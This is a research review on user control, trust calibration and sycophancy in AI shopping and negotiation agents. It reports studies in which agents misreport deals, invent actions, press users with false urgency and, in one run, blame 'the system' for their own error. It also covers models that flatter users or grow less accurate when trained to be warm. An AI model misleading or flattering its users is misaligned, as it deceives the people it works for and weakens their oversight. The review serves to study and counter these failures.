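Arzberger and colleagues argue that text prompts give users too little influence. People find many of their values hard to put into words, and even a well-worded prompt is just another instruction to a system whose workings they can't see or change. Users should instead have controls that stay in place between messages and let them inspect how the system interprets a request, set its limits and refuse its help.

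Their participants proposed a world map showing which regions an answer draws on, with a compass to shift its focus. They also wanted sliders to trade one value against another, filters for dates and languages, buttons to mark a response as misunderstood, and a way to rewind the conversation to the point where it went wrong. One participant asked for a "shut-the-fuck-up button". Some ideas were meant to limit use, such as a guide to when the model is likely to help, or a daily cap.

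The workshops are weak evidence that people need these controls. Arzberger and colleagues recruited the participants through their own academic networks, gave them pictures of buttons and sliders, and encouraged them to think beyond prompting. Several proposals were vague about what a control would do, and nobody built or tested any of the controls. The diaries are better evidence that prompting can be tiring and that some people won't do it, but they don't show that a slider would have worked better.

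The paper acknowledges that a control also needs an effective mechanism behind it, and suggests connecting sliders to the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing text, as one option. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested a related technique, called feature steering, on two Llama models. Steering changed the models' behaviour more than a simple prompt did, but it reduced their accuracy on questions with known answers by 19.9 percentage points in the smaller model and 13.5 in the larger one. The prompt caused no loss. The technique may improve, but for now a slider that makes Maya's agent give more weight to hens' welfare could also make its arithmetic less accurate.

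A control that sets an ordinary value in software avoids this problem. Maya's 5 euros belong in a number field that the payment program reads, and her accepted labels in a list of tick boxes. She can see both easily, and neither depends on the model's memory of the chat. Chat is still better for reasons, exceptions and anything the designer didn't foresee, such as friends coming to dinner. A designer could test this division by asking users to make the same change both ways, then comparing the next baskets to see whether the change was made and what side effects it had.

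## Perceived control and trust

Suppose Maya raises her limit from 5 to 8 euros on a settings page. The change works, but nothing she buys costs more than 5 euros extra, so her baskets look the same for weeks and she wonders whether the setting does anything. Another user could move a slider that has no effect and still feel in control. Designers therefore can't infer how much control users have from how much they feel they have, or the reverse.

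### What to measure

Perceived control is the user's belief that she can change what the agent does. Tests of steerability measure real control, which is how much her instructions and settings actually change the agent's behavior.

Trust also has separate parts. Trust in an agent's benevolence is confidence that it will protect the user's wellbeing, while trust in its competence is confidence in its skill. Maya might think that her agent tries to protect her wellbeing but misreads labels. If she instead suspects that it reads labels perfectly but favours the products that earn the supermarket most, more accurate label reading would not reassure her.

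A user's trust is calibrated when they rely on the agent as much as its reliability on the task at hand warrants, neither more nor less. Long and Chilton therefore warn designers not to assume that more trust, less checking or broader delegation is an improvement.

| What to measure | Sample question | Behaviour to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived control | "I was controlling M's understanding of me", or was M controlling it? | Does she try to correct a mistake she has noticed? |
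| Real control | None, because her opinion can't settle it | How many of her corrections show up in the next basket? |
| Trust in benevolence | "The agent puts my interests before the shop's" | Does she tell it her real budget? |
| Trust in competence | "The system performs reliably" | How often does she accept a basket without opening the details? |
| Calibrated trust | "Do you trust this result?", compared with whether the result is right | Does she accept right proposals and reject wrong ones? |

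The control item, where M is a chatbot, comes from *Trust and Perceived Control in Burnout Support Chatbots* (Degachi, Al Owayyed and Tielman, 2023). People mark a point from 1 to 7 between the two statements. The benevolence item was invented for Maya's case.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, combined the competence item into a trust score with two others, one comparing the system's output to a highly competent person's and one about how easy the system is to follow. None of these items measures whether users think the system is on their side, so a trust score like this can stay the same when perceived benevolence changes.

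Behaviour can mislead too. Maya may skip the details because she trusts the agent or because she is tired, so a designer needs both kinds of measure.

### An early test with a burnout chatbot

Degachi and her colleagues examined whether people feel more in control of a chatbot, and trust it more, when they can correct its suggestions. Their chatbot suggested three therapy goals to students and recent graduates. One randomly chosen group could only accept or reject each goal, while the other could also correct it. The software chose the goals from each person's answers to a burnout questionnaire, though the chatbot appeared to learn them from the conversation. Everyone received an irrelevant goal, then the most relevant one, then another irrelevant one.

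Of the 109 people recruited, 35 completed the final questionnaire. The chatbot often misunderstood what people wrote, and 11 of the 35 saw one goal or none. The researchers excluded these 11 people and one other who had skipped an item when they compared perceived control between the groups. That left 12 people who couldn't correct goals and 11 who could.

The result was a Bayes factor of 0.985. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

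Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect / probability of the data if there is none

A value near 1 means that the data support both hypotheses about equally, so the experiment doesn't show whether corrections raise perceived control. Degachi and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 154 to 216 people to study a medium-sized effect.

Next, they added the excluded participants back into the analysis and looked at how perceived control varied with trust across 33 people, whichever version they had used. A correlation (r) of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect positive one.

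| Perceived control and... | Correlation | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 0.448 | 7.150 |
| Competence | 0.291 | 1.232 |
| General trust | 0.222 | 0.749 |

The data are about seven times as likely if perceived control and benevolence are related as if they aren't. But the 95% interval for that correlation runs from 0.082 to 0.630, so the relationship could be very weak or quite strong. The data are too limited to show whether perceived control is related to competence or general trust.

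Degachi and colleagues conclude that perceived control had a positive impact on benevolence, but the correlation they found can't show cause. They tried to vary perceived control at random, but this had no clear effect, so the differences in perceived control could have had other causes. For example, a chatbot that keeps misunderstanding someone may seem both uncontrollable and uncaring to that person. Perceived benevolence could also increase perceived control, if people who think the chatbot cares about them read its replies as a response to their wishes.

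Another problem is that part of the correlation may come from asking similar questions twice. One of the five items in the control questionnaire asks whether the chatbot intended to help the user or to complete its own task, which is very close to asking about benevolence. Two others ask whether the person felt relaxed and confident.

The participants' comments are stronger evidence for allowing corrections than these figures are. Of the 26 people who commented on the feature, 20 wanted to be able to edit the goals or were glad that they could. That is a good reason to let people correct an agent, even if doing so doesn't make them trust it more.

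### Why earlier findings conflict

Psychologists have studied control and trust with simpler software. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found in *Algorithm Aversion* that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. People often avoided the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) reports three studies in which people had an incentive to forecast accurately and chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, and they performed better as a result. This held even when they could make only small changes.

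Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, found that correcting a system can lower people's trust in it rather than raise it. They showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly marked every human face with a box, with mistakes in 18 of them. Some participants deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones, believing the system would learn from this. The others only said whether the boxes in each photograph were right, and believed their answers would go to the researchers. People who made corrections trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when its accuracy improved from one round to the next.

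Placebo controls appear to work but do nothing. In *The Illusion of Control*, Vaccaro, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that people were more satisfied with a social media feed that had control settings, whether or not the settings worked.

The experiments measured different things, which explains part of the conflict between their findings. Dietvorst and colleagues recorded whether people chose to use an algorithm, whereas Honeycutt and colleagues asked what people thought of a system they had to use. Maya could let her agent fill the basket because she can fix its mistakes, yet trust it less each time she has to fix one.

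Correcting an error may also make it easier to remember. Honeycutt and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 by separating the act of making corrections from the belief that the system learns from them, which had gone together in 2020. In their first experiment, with 107 people, the face detector was right 80% of the time in every round. Telling people that it was learning made no detectable difference. But compared with people who only judged the photographs, those who redrew the boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse.

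This fits the idea about memory, but the evidence is weak. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and neither trust nor estimated accuracy differed reliably between the two groups, although the paper's abstract says corrections lowered both. In addition, two of the four groups came from the 2020 experiment, so the new experiment isn't a fully independent check.

Another possibility is that corrections lower trust when there is one right answer, but not when the answer is a matter of opinion. In the other two experiments, 144 crowdworkers and 94 students reviewed a system that sorted textbook passages into history or computer science and listed the five words that most influenced each decision. Some participants could edit this list, and which words belong on it is partly a matter of opinion. Editing had no detectable effect on their trust in the system or their estimates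 of its accuracy. In every group, people thought the system became more accurate over time, even though its accuracy stayed at 80%.

Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that editing the list felt more like bringing the system closer to one's own way of thinking than like fixing faults. That can't fully explain why the estimates rose, because they also rose among people who gave no feedback. Seeing the system's reasons may have made it look better to everyone. The researchers also note that they did not compare objective and subjective corrections within the same task.

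In the first of the 2026 experiments, users' corrections were also a kind of placebo, because the system never learned from them. They produced no detectable gain in trust or estimated accuracy. A placebo may work better for a social media feed because users can't easily tell whether the feed has improved, while anyone can see that a box is still around a tree. This is a guess, and a designer shouldn't use it to justify fake settings. If Maya believes a useless setting protects her egg rule, she may stop checking the eggs.

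For Maya's agent, these findings modestly support having software catch errors that have a clear right answer before she sees them, and giving her controls for matters of preference. She shouldn't have to correct "free-range" on a box of caged eggs every week, but only she can decide between chicken thighs and breast. She should still be able to correct both, because removing the correction button might keep her trusting an unreliable agent. If her estimate of the agent's accuracy falls while its error rate stays the same, making corrections may be drawing too much of her attention to its mistakes.

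### When users edit an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user control over an agent that handles everyday tasks. In the study, 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated tasks, such as repaying a credit card, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out one step at a time. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, approve or change each action, do both or do neither.

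The researchers asked every participant whether they trusted the plan and, later, the result. They counted an answer as calibrated if the participant trusted a correct plan or result or distrusted an incorrect one. The table shows average percentages.

| Measure | No involvement | Checks actions | Edits plan | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust in the plan | 51 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Calibrated trust in the result | 66 | 65 | 64 | 65 |
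| Task carried out correctly | 54 | 53 | 47 | 56 |

(The row on trust in the result leaves out cases where a user's edits had made the plan worse.)

Getting people involved did not help them judge the agent's work. Three of the original plans were good and three were faulty, but people mostly trusted both kinds. Across the groups, trust was calibrated in 75% to 97% of cases when the original plan was good, but in only 3% to 27% when it was faulty. Trusting every plan would produce a calibration score of about 50%, because half the plans were good. Involvement also had no significant effect on how much people said they trusted the agent.

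Letting users edit the assistant's plan helped with one faulty plan but damaged good ones. In a currency task, the faulty plan combined two transactions into one step. Nobody succeeded with the original plan, while 10% to 13% succeeded when they could edit it. But for setting an alarm, where the original plan was correct, success fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

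Checking the assistant's actions helped when there was a specific mistake to catch. For example, the assistant often chose a trip to Japan that didn't match the request, and success rose from 3–6% to 22–23% when people could intervene. He et al. conclude that designers should fit the user's involvement to the task.

The model was old even when the experiment appeared, and people had to learn an unusual format for the plans. A current agent would make different mistakes, and a better editor might do less damage. But a newer model wouldn't necessarily make people better at spotting a plausible plan that is wrong. The small Morae experiment, where an agent paused at choices that depended on the user's preferences, also suggests that involving users works best at specific decisions. The agent should ask Maya which chicken to buy, showing her the price and welfare label, rather than give her a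 twelve-step shopping plan to edit.

The experiment also shows why a trust questionnaire can't replace a test of judgment. People who were generally more inclined to trust such systems gave the assistant higher trust ratings but were slightly worse at judging its results (r = −0.174). If users keep approving plans that later fail, the designer should change what the plan shows them before adding more ways to edit it.

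### Telling people what the agent can do

A user may have control but not know how to use it, or may try to use a feature that doesn't exist. In *Transparent Conversational Agents*, Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent can prevent both problems by explaining its abilities during a conversation. They focused on the user's mental model, or picture of what the agent can do and how it will behave.

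Their analysis covered 52 people, who each used a voice agent to find recipes three times. The basic agent asked people to repeat themselves when it didn't understand. The other agent said more about what had gone wrong and what people could do instead. For example, if someone added three ingredients one at a time, it mentioned once that they could name several together.

After each conversation, people judged whether the agent had each of six abilities, two of which it lacked. They gained a point for each correct belief, lost one for each wrong belief and got none for "I do not know", so scores could range from −6 to 6.

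| Measure | Basic agent | Agent that explained its abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the first conversation | 2.65 | 2.38 |
| Score after the third conversation | 3.69 | 3.73 |
| Average length of what people said | 4.80 words | 5.61 words |

People spoke to the explaining agent in longer sentences, a statistically significant difference. Their mental models were no more accurate than the other group's, and they didn't rate the conversations more highly. Both groups learned with practice. With about 26 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly 1.5 points or more in the mental-model score, so it may have missed a smaller benefit from the explanations.

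Longer sentences weren't always more useful. In one conversation, the agent told the user they could give several preferences at once. The user asked for a tomato sauce with basil, and the agent then had no recipe that matched all the requests.

People also found it hard to learn what the agent couldn't do. One asked it to read a recipe aloud and got no result, but still wasn't sure the agent lacked this ability, because it had misunderstood other requests too. The agent could find recipes for a particular time of day, so another person thought it could probably filter them by season too, but it couldn't.

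Reimann and colleagues think explanations may matter most when people use an agent only once and have no time to learn from experience. For an agent that Maya uses every week, it seems enough to mention an ability or a limit when it affects what she is doing. If she asks for eggs from a particular farm, the agent can say, "I can compare welfare labels, but the shop doesn't tell me which farm the eggs come from." The experiment provides evidence that this kind of message changes what people say, but not yet that it improves their understanding. A designer can check users' understanding by asking them to predict what the agent would do with a new request, including one it can't handle.

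### Working out whether trust is calibrated

Suppose Maya's agent makes 100 proposals over several months, 85 of them right and 15 wrong. She accepts 95, including 12 of the wrong ones.

| | Maya accepts | Maya rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal is right | 83 | 2 | 85 |
| Proposal is wrong | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong proposals that she accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right proposals that she rejects:

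over-reliance = 12 / 15 = 80%

under-reliance = 2 / 85 = 2.4%

Maya's over-reliance is 80% whether she rates her trust in the agent at 3 or 7 out of 7. A friendlier tone or flattery could raise her rating without helping her catch more mistakes.

The problem is hard to see in her overall score. By the measure that He and colleagues used, she judges 83 + 3 = 86 of the 100 proposals correctly. She would score 85 if she accepted everything without looking, so her checking improves the result by just one proposal.

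Comparing totals can also mislead. If Maya accepted 85 of 100 proposals at random, her acceptance rate would match the agent's 85% accuracy, but she would still accept about 85% of the wrong ones. To be well calibrated, she has to accept right proposals much more often than wrong ones.

Extra suspicion also leads people to reject good proposals, so the aim is to reduce the combined cost of both errors rather than to eliminate over-reliance. Suppose a user loses 6 euros for each wrong proposal she accepts and 4 euros for each right one she rejects. She now accepts 12 wrong proposals and rejects 2 right ones, which costs her 12 × 6 + 2 × 4 = 80 euros. If clearer labels led her to accept only 5 wrong proposals but reject 7 right ones, the cost would fall to 5 × 6 + 7 × 4 = 58 euros. The labels are worthwhile if the extra checking takes less than 22 euros' worth of her time and effort.

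Fifteen wrong proposals are too few to estimate her over-reliance precisely. She accepted 12, which gives a 95% interval of about 55% to 93%. A designer can get more data by combining many users' decisions or planting harmless errors in test baskets, but should still treat one user's figure as a rough estimate.

The calculation also requires knowing which proposals were wrong. Anyone can check whether eggs came from caged hens, but only Maya can say which of two dinners was the better choice, and she may need to review the prices and alternatives later to decide.

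### A test that separates real and apparent control

None of the experiments above varied real and apparent control separately while keeping the quality of the results the same. A designer could do this with a shopping agent, a budget for test orders, and four groups of participants. Everyone could swap products in the basket, but the agent would learn from the swaps of only half the participants. Within each half, half would see a settings panel and a message confirming each change.

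| | The agent learns from the user's changes | The agent doesn't learn from them |
|---|---|---|
| Settings panel and confirmations | Working control | Placebo control |
| No panel or confirmations | Hidden influence | Neither |

An agent that learns will probably produce better baskets, and people might trust it more for that reason alone. To rule this out, the researchers could pair each person whose agent learns with someone whose agent doesn't. Both would receive the same number of errors each week, but only the first person's errors would depend on the changes she had made. The messages to both would also need to be equally neutral, because a reproach can change how people feel about an agent however much control they have.

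After several orders, participants would answer separate questions about perceived control, benevolence and competence. The control questions shouldn't ask whether the agent wants to help, to avoid the overlap with benevolence that occurred in the burnout study. The researchers would also measure real control by checking the next baskets, and over-reliance by checking whether participants accept planted errors, such as barn eggs offered to someone who had asked for free-range.

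A small trial should come first, to check that people notice the panel and that the agent learns. Degachi and colleagues found out only afterwards that their correction feature had no clear effect on perceived control. For the main test, 250 people would be a reasonable minimum, close to the 244 that He and colleagues calculated for a medium effect in their four-group design. Detecting a smaller effect would require many more people.

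If the panel raises perceived control equally with and without learning, a designer can't use ratings of control to judge whether a setting works. If the panel also raises over-reliance in the placebo group, the false impression of control does harm. If people in the hidden-influence group feel powerless even though every swap improves their next basket, the designer could add a short confirmation, such as "I'll choose thighs next week too", and check that the thighs arrive.

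Because some participants would receive false confirmations, the researchers should use products that can't hurt anyone, leave allergies and medicines out of the test, and explain the deception afterwards. The test should also last long enough for people to notice that a setting does nothing. A placebo that raises satisfaction on the first evening could lower trust by the fourth order, when Maya still finds caged eggs in her basket.

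## Keeping the agent from steering the user

Maya's agent decides which products she sees, in what order, and how it describes them, so it can change what she wants while appearing to follow her wishes. Chen and colleagues borrow a test from Sax's work on health apps, which counts influence as manipulative when it works its way into a person's decision instead of engaging with the person openly. An ordinary chat message can fail that test even if the designer didn't intend it to, because an agent can pick up a pushy phrase from its training, and a supermarket that runs the agent may earn more on organic eggs.

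| Kind of influence | What steers Maya | A neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Leading question | "You wouldn't want to go back to caged eggs, would you?" | "Which eggs would you like this week: caged, barn or free-range?" |
| Selective options | The agent shows two organic boxes and leaves out a cheaper free-range one | "Four boxes fit your rule. Here they are, cheapest first." |
| Default | A box next to "Raise my limit to 8 euros" is already ticked | The limit stays at 5 euros, and the box is empty |
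| Flattering summary | "You're a compassionate shopper who always puts animals first." | "You paid extra for eggs in eight of your last ten orders, and for meat in four." |
| False urgency | "Confirm now or you'll lose this chicken!" | "You can change the order until 8 p.m. I don't know whether the chicken will sell out." |

The rewrites still have some influence, since one box has to come first and the agent needs a default if Maya doesn't answer. But she can see why the cheapest box is first and ask for a different order, and the default is what she last agreed to. The flattering summary may be the hardest to resist. It is easy to accept because it is pleasant and vague, and someone who has accepted that she "always puts animals first" will find it awkward to turn down the organic lamb.

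### How often agents mislead the users they consult

An agent that asks for approval has to describe what the user is approving, and its description can be wrong. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when agents negotiate with each other. In four of its seven games, the agents negotiated a price or pay rate (for a generic good, a used car, a bicycle and an engineer's contract). In one they split 100 dollars, and in the other two they divided items such as food and firewood that each side valued differently. Each of eight language models played every game against itself 100 times in each setting.

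Without a user, the agent received a written description of what its side wanted and negotiated alone. With an active user, one agent had to learn this by asking. The user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, gave guidance at the start, answered questions during the negotiation and had to approve the final deal. A passive user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". In another setting, the user gave guidance at the start and was then passive.

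Another model then searched the transcripts for three ways the agent could mislead the user: misreporting the negotiation, including by leaving out an important alternative; claiming to have done something it hadn't; and pressing the user with baseless urgency. A run counted if it contained any of these. For the other side, the model looked for inaccurate claims, baseless urgency and offers outside the scope of the deal.

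| Setting | Runs with misconduct towards the user | Runs with misconduct towards the other side | Change in payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No user | Not possible | 2.6% | (baseline) |
| Passive user | 8.6% | 3.7% | −0.3% |
| Guidance at the start only | 8.8% | 4.1% | +7.0% |
| Active user | 14.3% | 5.5% | +13.7% |

The 14.3% is therefore a share of negotiations, not of messages or users. Misreporting was the most common problem, occurring in 13.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for invented actions and 2.5% for baseless urgency. The figures don't show intent, because they also include cases where an agent miscopied a price.

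One run shows how an error can grow. The two sides were dividing books, hats and a ball, and the other agent offered both hats. The simulated user's agent reported an offer of both hats and the ball, and the user accepted. The agent then identified its mistake in its private reasoning. But when it asked for final approval, it told the user that "the system" wanted a different deal from the one the agent had negotiated. The user saw the recorded terms and refused them, but still believed the agent's story and told it to go back to a deal that nobody had offered.

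The share of runs in which a model misled an active user ranged from 1.6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 50% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the only one of the eight models from 2025. The other seven averaged 9.2%. If Maya's agent negotiated ten orders with the shop and misled her as often as the agents in these games, with each error independent of the others, the chance of it misleading her at least once would be 79% at the average rate for all eight models and 15% at GPT-5.6 Terra's rate.

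Misleading the user didn't lead to better deals. The correlation between an agent's misconduct and its payout was close to zero, so a designer who tracks only the prices an agent obtains would miss the problem. Agents with an active user also misrepresented that user to the other side more often, presenting a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.4% of runs, compared with 2.9% without a user.

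The experiment can't show that a user's presence makes agents dishonest towards that user, because an agent without a user has nobody to mislead. The increase in misconduct towards the other side is better evidence that a user's presence changes behaviour, and longer negotiations explain only about a third of that increase. All the users were simulated, so real people might ask sharper questions or trust the agent more. The model that judged the transcripts agreed fairly well with one of the researchers on 20 runs (F1 of 0.84).

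In follow-up tests on four of the models, Pan and colleagues let the user read the whole negotiation. The agents misled the user about as often as before (13.9% of runs, compared with 13.4%). Removing the final approval cut the rate to 4.3%, probably because the agent no longer had to describe the deal. This doesn't justify taking away Maya's veto, because software, rather than the agent, can fill in the terms on the approval screen, as it should in order reports.

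### What flattery does to judgement

Sycophancy is an agent's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models took the poster's side in 51% of cases.

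The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. They randomly assigned each person to a sycophantic version or one that was willing to disagree. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more, rated its answers 9% higher and were more willing to use it again. This evidence is about what people intended to do after one conversation, so it doesn't establish the "dependence" in the paper's title.

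Other evidence suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 people in the United States ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as investing money, estimating taxes or sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away, talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, or talked to one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

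The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. The paper's figures imply that an argument came up in about 40% of conversations when it supported the person's leaning and in 26% when it opposed it. (The paper reports a gap of 29 percentage points, which is the sum of the gaps for people leaning each way.) Yet talking to the chatbot brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and made answers slightly more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. Of 249 researchers who made a prediction, 82% had expected the chatbot to push people further apart.

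The more sycophantic chatbot raised supporting arguments in about 45% of conversations and opposing ones in 15%. Most of the moderating effect disappeared, and people's choices were no longer reliably different from those of people who hadn't chatted. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that sycophancy influences choices, but that the useful information in the advice usually outweighs its effect.

Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a frank one, so their result shows what people lose when an agent flatters them. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a mildly flattering chatbot with no chatbot, so their result shows whether people are better off without the advice. The experiments also covered different subjects, and few people feel personally judged by a tax estimate. Maya may therefore get useful advice from a slightly flattering agent when she compares labels, but she should be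 more wary when she asks whether it was all right to break her own rule.

The experiments also produced conflicting results about what people like. In the more recent one, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. Users may like about as much agreement as current chatbots offer, which would give companies little reason to increase or reduce it.

### Whether a warm agent is less accurate

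People in the Delft focus groups asked for empathy, so it is important to know its downsides. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the replies in real conversations to make them warmer and trained five models on the result. They then asked the original and the warm models factual questions, including medical ones. The table shows how much more often the warm models were wrong.

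| What the user's message contained | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Only the question | 7.4 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These are large increases, since the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

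Three of the models also went through the same training with replies in a cold, blunt style. Their error rates changed by between 3 points worse and 13 points better, which suggests that the warmth, not the extra training, did the damage. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes this, arguing that new training data can weaken a model whatever its tone, and that a fair comparison needs a model trained on the same data in a neutral style. The cold models' results partly address this objection, because those models learned from the same conversations. But bluntness may itself improve accuracy, which would hide some of the harm from the data. Warmth probably made these five models less accurate, but the size of the effect is less certain.

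Most designers set an agent's tone with written instructions rather than by training the model. In an earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tested this approach on two models. The effect was weaker and less consistent than with training, but errors still rose by up to 12 points in one model and 14 in the other when the user stated a false belief. A designer can run a similar check by having a tester write, "It's been an awful week. Barn eggs come from hens that go outside, don't they?" A kind reply is fine as long as it also says that barn hens live indoors.

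The evidence that flattery makes people feel more in the right comes from older models, and the five models in the warmth study all date from 2024, so both effects may be larger or smaller in current models. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, used seven models from 2026. Conlon and Schwardmann ran their experiment in March 2026 with GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o, and sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. On average, those models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot, with no clear trend over time.

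How a designer accesses the model can also matter. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) tested models on the same 1,000 posts by people whom the Reddit community had judged to be at fault, using both the public app and the developer interface. Social sycophancy differed between the two. A designer should therefore test the finished product with the settings that users will have.

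### When a present wish conflicts with a long-term goal

In November, Maya told her agent that she wanted to stop buying the cheapest chicken. On a Thursday in March, when money is tight, she writes, "Cheapest chicken this week, please." The agent could say nothing, remind her of what she said or argue with her. Chen and colleagues cite Gabriel's list of what an agent might try to follow: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences as shown by behaviour, interests or values. Maya's instruction now conflicts with the value she stated in November.

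The case for deference is that Maya knows things the agent doesn't. She has seen her bank balance, and she may have changed her mind since November, in which case her latest message would be better evidence of what she wants than a stored sentence. It is also her money. If the agent obeys and she regrets it, the mistake is limited to one cheap chicken, whereas if the agent resists, it takes over a decision she never gave it.

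However, deference has a weakness when people use an agent because they want to change. For Chen and colleagues, one reason to have such an agent is that it can help people keep to their values when a passing desire conflicts with them. They want the user and the agent to weigh short-term and long-term wishes together, rather than have the agent decide what is right for the user.

The agent can do this with reminders that the user has authorised. In November, it could have asked Maya whether she wanted a reminder if she later chose the cheapest chicken. If she had said yes, it would now write, "You asked me to remind you that you wanted meat from animals that had been outside. Shall I order the standard chicken?" The agent adds no opinion of its own, and she can answer with one tap.

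Critics of paternalism can reply that an earlier decision doesn't automatically override a later one. In November, Maya didn't know how expensive March would be, and she can hardly consent in advance to every situation in which she might get a reminder. A reminder can also make her feel guilty, even if it uses her own words. And it can serve someone else's interests. A supermarket's agent that always reminds her about animal welfare, but never about her plan to save money, steers her toward more expensive orders.

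Much of the dispute depends on whether the message is a lapse or a change of mind, and the agent can't tell which from a single order. A reminder helps Maya if she would be glad of it the next day, but only gets in her way if she has revised her goal. The agent should therefore give the reminder only if she asked for one, give it once, and then do what she says, without guessing which case it is. After she has overruled the reminder two or three times, the agent should ask whether to keep it. It should also offer the same kind of reminder for her budget.

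An agent can follow a request without approving of it. "Done, the standard chicken is in your basket" is enough. "Great choice, you deserve a break!" would be sycophantic, and "Are you sure?" would be a challenge the user didn't ask for. If an agent gets this balance wrong, the logs will show users switching reminders off or starting to buy the product elsewhere.

### Safeguards

A warning label is the easiest safeguard to add, and legislators in California and New York have considered requiring labels for some chatbots. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested labels with 2,610 people, who talked to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o about a real conflict. Some saw no label, and some saw a label saying only that the chatbot was AI. For others, the label also warned that the chatbot might agree with them even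 when they were wrong, and some of these labels added a sentence about the harm this can do.

The two stronger labels lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but they didn't reliably change how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. The strongest label may still have a small benefit, because the plausible range for its effect includes a drop of 0.20 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. Even so, a label seems a weak defence. It can make Maya's trust look better calibrated in a questionnaire while the agent influences her as much as before.

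Changing what the agent does is more promising.

| Safeguard | In Maya's case | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced options | Each chicken comes with its main advantage and drawback | More one-sided arguments changed people's choices in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment |
| Visible reasons | "First in the list because it is the cheapest that fits your rule" | Letting simulated users read the negotiation didn't make agents more honest |
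| A delay before saving a major change | A new limit of 8 euros applies to this order and becomes permanent only if she confirms it next week | An argument from costs |
| Retesting with reversed wording | The agent asks once about raising the limit and once about keeping it | Conlon and Schwardmann used reversed messages to measure sycophancy in models |
| An easy way to decline | "Keep my rule" is as prominent as "Change it", and silence changes nothing | Focus group participants wanted "stop" to end the conversation |

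The evidence for balanced options is indirect, but it comes from a randomised experiment in which people made real choices. The instructions for the more sycophantic chatbot changed its tone as well as its arguments, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of balance. The options can be balanced without being described at equal length. For example, if a label guarantees nothing about how the animals live, the agent should say so and not invent an advantage.

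Visible reasons help only if Maya can check them. If the agent says "cheapest that fits your rule," she can look up the price and the rule. She has nothing outside the agent to check "best for someone with your values" against, and a fluent explanation of that kind can persuade people to give up their own view. Pan and colleagues' test with the open transcript also suggests that designers shouldn't expect visibility alone to improve the agent's conduct, so a person or program has to compare the agent's claims with the record.

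Delaying a permanent change does little harm when the change isn't urgent. If Maya agrees to a higher spending limit while the agent is showing her pictures of hens in a meadow, she can still have the better eggs tonight. A week later, the agent asks in neutral words whether to make the new limit permanent, and restores the old one if she doesn't answer. The delay should never apply to allergies or to requests to spend less, because keeping the old rule in those cases could do harm.

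Asking a question again with the wording reversed can test whether the user's answer, or the agent's, depends on the phrasing. If Maya says yes to both "Should I raise your limit to 8 euros?" and "Should I keep your limit at 5 euros?", her answers reflect the wording, and the agent should leave the limit unchanged. Asking everyone every question twice would be tiresome, so this check belongs in trials with volunteers or before a major change.

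A designer can test the agent by asking it the same question many times, favouring one option in half the trials and the other option in the rest. Suppose the agent mentions outdoor access in 18 of 20 replies when the tester favours free-range chicken, but in only 9 of 20 when the tester favours standard chicken. The facts about the chickens are the same, so the gap comes from the agent's tendency to agree with the tester. The designer can then change the agent's instructions and repeat the test to see whether the gap shrinks.

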